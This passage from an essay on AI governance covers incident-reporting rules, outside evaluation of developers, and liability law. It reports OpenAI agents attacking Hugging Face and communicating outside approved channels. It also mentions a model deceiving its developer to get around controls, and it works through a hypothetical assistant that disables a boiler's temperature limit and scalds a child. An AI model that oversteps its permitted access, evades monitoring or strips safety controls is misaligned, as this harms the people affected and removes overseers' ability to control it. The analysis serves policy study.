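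This kind of monitoring depends partly on the model writing down its reasoning, because a monitor can catch cheating more easily when the plan to cheat appears there. OpenAI therefore also tests how easy its models are to monitor. No developer can monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computers.

Some laws also require developers to report what monitoring finds. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect information about how their systems perform after sale and to report serious incidents. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also track and report such incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which these providers can use to show compliance, sets more precise reporting deadlines. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, and Illinois lawmakers have considered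 a bill on the same subject, SB 315.

| Rule | Applies from | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
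| AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment | Usually 15 days, and less for the gravest incidents |

The American deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident or determines that it happened, so they may start late for a company that isn't monitoring its model. Hugging Face, for example, discovered the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

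What gets reported also depends on what counts as an incident. California's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside it unless, for example, the model deceived its developer to get around its controls. OpenAI says its internal response plan covers more kinds of incident than the law requires it to report, and the public may never hear about the others. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had disclosed far fewer, but the state's figure is an allegation, and the two may be counting different things.

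Incident reports are also a poor way to learn about new abilities that haven't yet done harm. A customer who discovers that a writing assistant can plan cyberattacks has no incident to report. Developers can look for such discoveries by following public benchmarks, research papers and code-sharing sites, as Goemans and colleagues recommend, but people who want to misuse an ability have reason to keep it secret.

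### Governing more than the model

Goemans and colleagues want to supplement model testing with other kinds of oversight. The most direct is to hold firms that build on a model responsible for testing their own products, if those products can do much more than the model alone. Each firm knows its own scaffold best, and the model's developer could help by explaining what its own tests did and didn't cover.

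So many firms build products on foundation models that it is hard to decide which ones should run advanced safety tests. Most products add little to a model's abilities, so requiring the tests for every language-learning app would be wasteful. But a regulator would have to examine a great many products to find the few that add a lot. Public rankings of AI agents could help, though they won't include an attacker's private scaffold.

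Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, try to reduce this burden. They consider it unsustainable to tailor an assessment to every agentic system, and propose a standard list of the actions a system can take on its own, such as running code, making payments or sending official messages. Each action comes with known risks and suggested controls. If the supermarket chain connected its writing assistant to email, it would add "official communication" to the list and adopt the matching controls without starting a new assessment from scratch. This should work well for new tools, but it would help less with an ability the model had all along, because nobody would have added anything to the list.

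Khoo and colleagues also doubt that regulators could apply the sliding scales of authority and autonomy that Engin and Hand propose, because both the scales and the thresholds are hard to quantify.

Another approach is to regulate the company that develops the AI. A regulator could require it to have a safety committee, channels for employees to report concerns, or even a licence. These requirements apply whether a new ability comes from training or from a scaffold. But companies can treat them as a formality, they may favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and they don't cover people who use open-weight models at home.

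OpenAI's agreement with outside assessors shows how hard it is for outsiders to inspect a company. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company signed up four organisations for a first phase, and ITPro reports that they can access unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment requires. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell well short of the promise. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat, and only two seem able to talk to employees.

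One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may remove confidential material from the reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The company says that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. The limits on publishing what employees say still seem a serious weakness, because their casual remarks may be the earliest sign that a model has done something unexpected.

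Governments or companies could also limit what an agent can access, give it an identifier that links it to its owner, or require it to use approved channels to communicate with other agents. They could test agents in groups, which might have revealed some of what OpenAI's agents did together in July. The main weakness of these rules is enforcement. An identifier helps only if websites turn away agents that lack one, and a criminal can build an agent without one. Approved channels didn't stop OpenAI's agents from finding another way to communicate.

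Companies that rent out computing power could also watch for misuse by checking customers' identities, scanning some of their activity, or looking for unusual bursts of computation. This is one of the few proposals aimed directly at inference gain, since an attacker who needs a lot of computing time usually has to rent it. But customers send these companies confidential work, and privacy law and contracts may forbid such scanning.

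False alarms make the privacy problem worse. Suppose 10 of a cloud company's million customers are using AI to plan attacks, and a scanner flags 90% of them along with 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. Goemans and colleagues think combining signals is more promising. If a second, independent check had the same error rates, both checks would flag about 8 attackers and 100 innocent customers. That is few enough to investigate, but the checks may not be independent, because a legitimate security firm could easily set off both.

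All these forms of oversight will probably still miss some dangerous abilities, so Goemans and colleagues also recommend making society harder to damage. For example, American policy directs federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. A supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing which model, if any, helped the customer design it. Cyberattacks have no similar checkpoint, because an attacker doesn't need to order materials.

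## Who is liable when a system does more than it was supplied to do

When testing and monitoring miss an ability and somebody gets hurt, the victim will want compensation, but the maker and the user may both be able to say truthfully that they didn't foresee what the system did.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they control it, and to control it they need some idea of what it will do. Matthias argued that nobody has this kind of control over a machine that keeps learning in use, so blaming its maker or operator would be unfair. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

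Most current language models have fixed weights, so they aren't quite the machines Matthias described. But his argument depends on people being unable to predict what a machine will do, and an ability that nobody discovers until after release also makes a model unpredictable.

One reply is that the law already assigns risks like this to people and firms. An employer usually pays for harm that an employee causes at work, even if the employer chose and trained the employee carefully. Under strict liability, the manufacturer of a defective kettle pays for the burns it causes without proof that the manufacturer was careless. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people choose the arrangements under which they build and use machines.

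Strict liability works better for compensation than for blame. A court can order a careful company to pay without anybody thinking worse of it, and Matthias could still say that nobody deserved blame for the accident. Strict liability can also make accidents less likely. A company can't guard specifically against an ability it doesn't know about, but it can test for longer, give the system fewer permissions and buy insurance.

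In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament said that ordinary liability rules fell short for robots that learn from experience and behave unforeseeably (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). A proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to fill this gap, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The EU's reformed law on defective products now fills part of the gap.

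### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It applies to products that go on the market after December 8, 2026. (The original wording was "after 9 December", while the old law covered products sold before that date, so a product first sold on December 9 would have fallen under neither. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.)

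The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now counts software as a product. Its explanatory recitals add that this includes software used through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system, as the AI Act defines it, is its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in that software.

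The directive entitles only natural persons to compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't give rise to a claim by themselves. The job applicants whom the supermarket chain's writing assistant rejected would therefore have to rely on other laws, as would Hugging Face, because it is a company.

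Information isn't a product either, so the directive doesn't apply to the contents of an e-book. It is less clear how a court would rule if a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice. The victim could argue that defective software caused the injury, and the maker could argue that the cause was information, which the directive doesn't cover.

### An assistant that overrides a boiler

Suppose in 2027 a firm in the EU sells a household assistant built on another company's foundation model. The assistant controls the lights, heating and hot water. A father asks it to make sure there is enough hot water for three baths. The boiler has a temperature limit, but the assistant works out from error messages how to remove it with an undocumented service command, and does so. The water scalds his daughter. Nobody trained the model to bypass safety controls, and neither company had tested whether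 it could.

A court would ask whether the assistant was as safe as the public has a right to expect, not whether the firm had been careless. It would consider how people could be expected to use the assistant, what other products they would connect to it, and how any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale affected it. Asking for more hot water is an ordinary use, and a boiler is an obvious product to connect. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion, because it treats unpredictability as a reason to hold the maker liable.

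The family must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If their claim is plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, such as the assistant's logs. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works. The firm can rebut these presumptions, for instance by showing that the father entered the command himself.

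The family could claim the full amount from the assistant's maker, or from the model company if the model was a defective component. The model company might answer that the defect lay in the assistant's design, because the assistant's maker had connected the model to a boiler without suitable limits. The directive allows component makers that defence.

Neither company can use its contract terms to avoid liability to the family, and a warning that the assistant "may behave unexpectedly" wouldn't make a defective product safe. The AI Act is more lenient, since a provider can avoid its duty to help by ruling out high-risk uses. But the directive protects fewer people. A baker would have no claim under it if the assistant had ruined a boiler used only for work.

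### Abilities present at release and abilities added later

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The directive restricts this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls, including any product for which it can still supply updates. The table shows how these rules apply to different sources of a dangerous ability.

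| Source of the ability | Could the maker argue that the defect arose later? |
|---|---|
| The system had it at release, but nobody knew | Probably not, because the defect was already there |
| The maker's own update added it | No |
| The system kept learning under the maker's control | No |
| It came from an add-on that the maker authorised | No, and the add-on's maker may be liable too |
| A customer connected tools without the maker's consent | Possibly |

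The last row would cover many scaffolds. A manufacturer doesn't consent to an add-on just by making the connection possible or failing to forbid it. If another company substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it, that company becomes liable as a manufacturer.

The original maker may still be liable if it fails to provide an update needed for safety. Suppose users report that a popular add-on lets the household assistant override boilers. If the maker could block this with an update but does nothing, it will have more trouble arguing that someone else caused the defect.

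The most important defence for emergent abilities is the development risk defence. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible. The standard isn't what the manufacturer itself knew, so the assistant's maker can't succeed just by saying that it never thought to test the model on boilers. The defence fails if a published prompting technique would have revealed the ability.

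The maker's defence would be stronger if finding the ability required a technique that nobody had yet invented. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the legal test as specific to the product and the defect, so general awareness that models have hidden abilities might not defeat the defence. But the maker has to prove that no available method would have found the ability, and it can't do that just by showing that its own tests missed it.

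The relevant date is also open to argument. The directive refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control. One recital mentions only the period of control, which for a cloud service could last until the accident. On that reading, a technique invented after release could defeat the defence. Member states may also exclude the defence for certain kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

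Victims normally have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts that period. Under the recitals, this includes substantial modifications that result from an AI system's continuous learning.

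### Unfinished national laws

A directive requires each member state to pass its own law, and the deadline was December 9, 2026. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* listed ten countries with published drafts and only one, Hungary, with an adopted law. On November 3, Eversheds Sutherland counted Hungary and Croatia as finished and found no significant reported progress in 13 countries, including France and Spain. This count seems to have missed Germany, which published its act on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

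Other countries were running late. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on December 4 that Ireland had not yet published a draft, although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported the same day that Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

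The delays could affect claims, because people generally can't directly enforce a directive against a private company. If a family bought the household assistant on December 10 in a country that had not yet implemented the directive, they might have to rely on the old national law, under which it was uncertain whether software counted as a product. They might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

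The national laws also differ, although the rules were meant to be uniform. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, so victims can benefit from it more easily. German courts can order third parties to disclose evidence, so a family that sued only the assistant's maker might still get documents from the model company. An independent expert can examine secrets such as training data before the other side sees them.

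Britain is considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Its consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and the government will decide later whether to legislate.

### The claim that the AI acted by itself

In the best-known case on this claim, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died in 2022. Its answer indicated that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline didn't allow this, as another page on its website explained, and it refused him the refund.

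Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), he held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C\$812, including interest and fees.

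The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it involved a wrong answer rather than a surprising ability. It also rested on negligence, so it doesn't settle whether a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would be liable. But ordinary law was enough to make the company pay for a financial loss that the Product Liability Directive wouldn't cover.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue about causation, what they could have foreseen, and whether someone else was at fault.

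AB 316 therefore does not impose strict liability. If the boiler accident happened in California, the assistant's maker couldn't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the accident on its own, but it could answer a negligence claim by saying that no reasonable company would have foreseen the accident. An emergent ability that no one had specified or known about would strengthen that argument. The family might have a better chance with a product liability claim, if the court accepted that the assistant was a product.

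Some American states have also ruled out legal personhood for AI, which would allow a system to own property or be sued. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also cover nonhumans such as animals and natural features. An Ohio bill from 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient. These measures make it harder for a company to transfer its debts to a machine, but they don't determine whether the machine's developer, owner or user should pay.

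### Treating AI systems like agents

Other proposals move away from the tool model by borrowing from agency law, which covers people who act for someone else, the principal. An agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the principal is usually liable for what the agent does within its authority. A leading summary of American agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as an agent. But in 2024 the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed treating AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Courts would judge a system's behaviour by an objective standard of care and hold the people and companies behind it responsible.

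Under this approach, the deployer would often pay. That could help the rejected job applicants, who have no claim under the Product Liability Directive. It would also give the supermarket chain a reason to be careful about which decisions it delegates. The model company would have less reason to change its behaviour, unless the chain could recover some of the money from it.

An unforeseen ability makes the analogy with human agents harder to use, because principals can often avoid liability when an agent acts far outside its authority. A victim can then sue a human agent personally, but an AI agent has no money to pay damages. To protect victims, the law would have to make the deployer or maker liable even for unauthorised acts, and the analogy would then explain less. It may also be unclear who the principal is when many people instruct the same agent, as they did with Team Agent.

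O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should place duties on AI agents themselves, and that developers should design them to refuse illegal actions. This might prevent some harm, but a system that owns nothing can't pay a fine, so a person or company would still have to pay if an agent broke its duties.

### Giving a system limited legal status

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposed legal personhood as a practical legal device. Legal personhood needn't imply consciousness, since companies already have it.

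The difficulty is where the money would come from. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing \$50 million of harm, and its owner could halve that chance for \$100,000 a year. If the owner is liable for everything, the precaution saves an expected \$250,000 and is worth buying. If the system is the only defendant and has a fund of \$1 million, the precaution saves the fund just \$5,000. In general, the precaution pays for itself only if

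$$c < \Delta p \times \min(H, F),$$

where $c$ is its cost, $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the chance of an accident, $H$ is the harm and $F$ is the money available to pay for it. A small fund leaves victims without compensation and gives the owner little reason to prevent the accident.

Compulsory insurance could increase $F$, and insurers could charge more for riskier systems. But a government could require the owner to buy the same insurance without making the system a person. Limited legal status would be more useful if nobody could find the owner, as with an agent that kept running on rented computers and held cryptocurrency. There is a precedent in maritime law, where a claimant can often have a ship seized without suing its owner personally, but this works because the ship is worth something.

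### A fourth actor in society

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose that law and policy treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They don't attribute personhood or consciousness to these systems. They argue that AI systems already exercise power when they screen job applicants, decide on loans or control the flow of information, and that rules written for tools don't account for how this changes the balance between the other three actors. They recommend checks and balances modelled on the separation of powers and federalism.

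Calling an AI system an actor may be useful for studying harms that no individual can take to court, such as a gradual change in what the public knows. But it doesn't give an injured person anyone to sue, so a separate rule would have to determine who pays. Whether the proposal deterred developers or deployers would depend on which of them the checks and balances constrained.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also criticise policymakers for treating AI as a product in one law, infrastructure in another and a platform in a third. They regard this patchwork as incoherent and compare it to American law on cryptocurrency, which can be property for tax purposes, a commodity to one regulator and a security to another. Overlapping rules can conflict, but there may be good reasons to classify the same thing differently for different legal purposes. A shepherd may work with a dog as a partner, while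 the dog is legally property and the shepherd is liable if it bites a walker.

The law can similarly treat an AI system as a product even if it works as a partner. A couple might plan a house move with an AI agent that shares their goal, makes suggestions and adjusts to their decisions. If a defect then causes it to delete their family photographs, they can claim the cost of recovering them under the Product Liability Directive, and the court doesn't have to decide whether the agent was their partner. It could still matter if the maker advertised the agent as a partner, because courts consider how a company presents its product when they decide how safe it should be. A company that promises a trustworthy partner may find it harder to argue that customers should have expected less.
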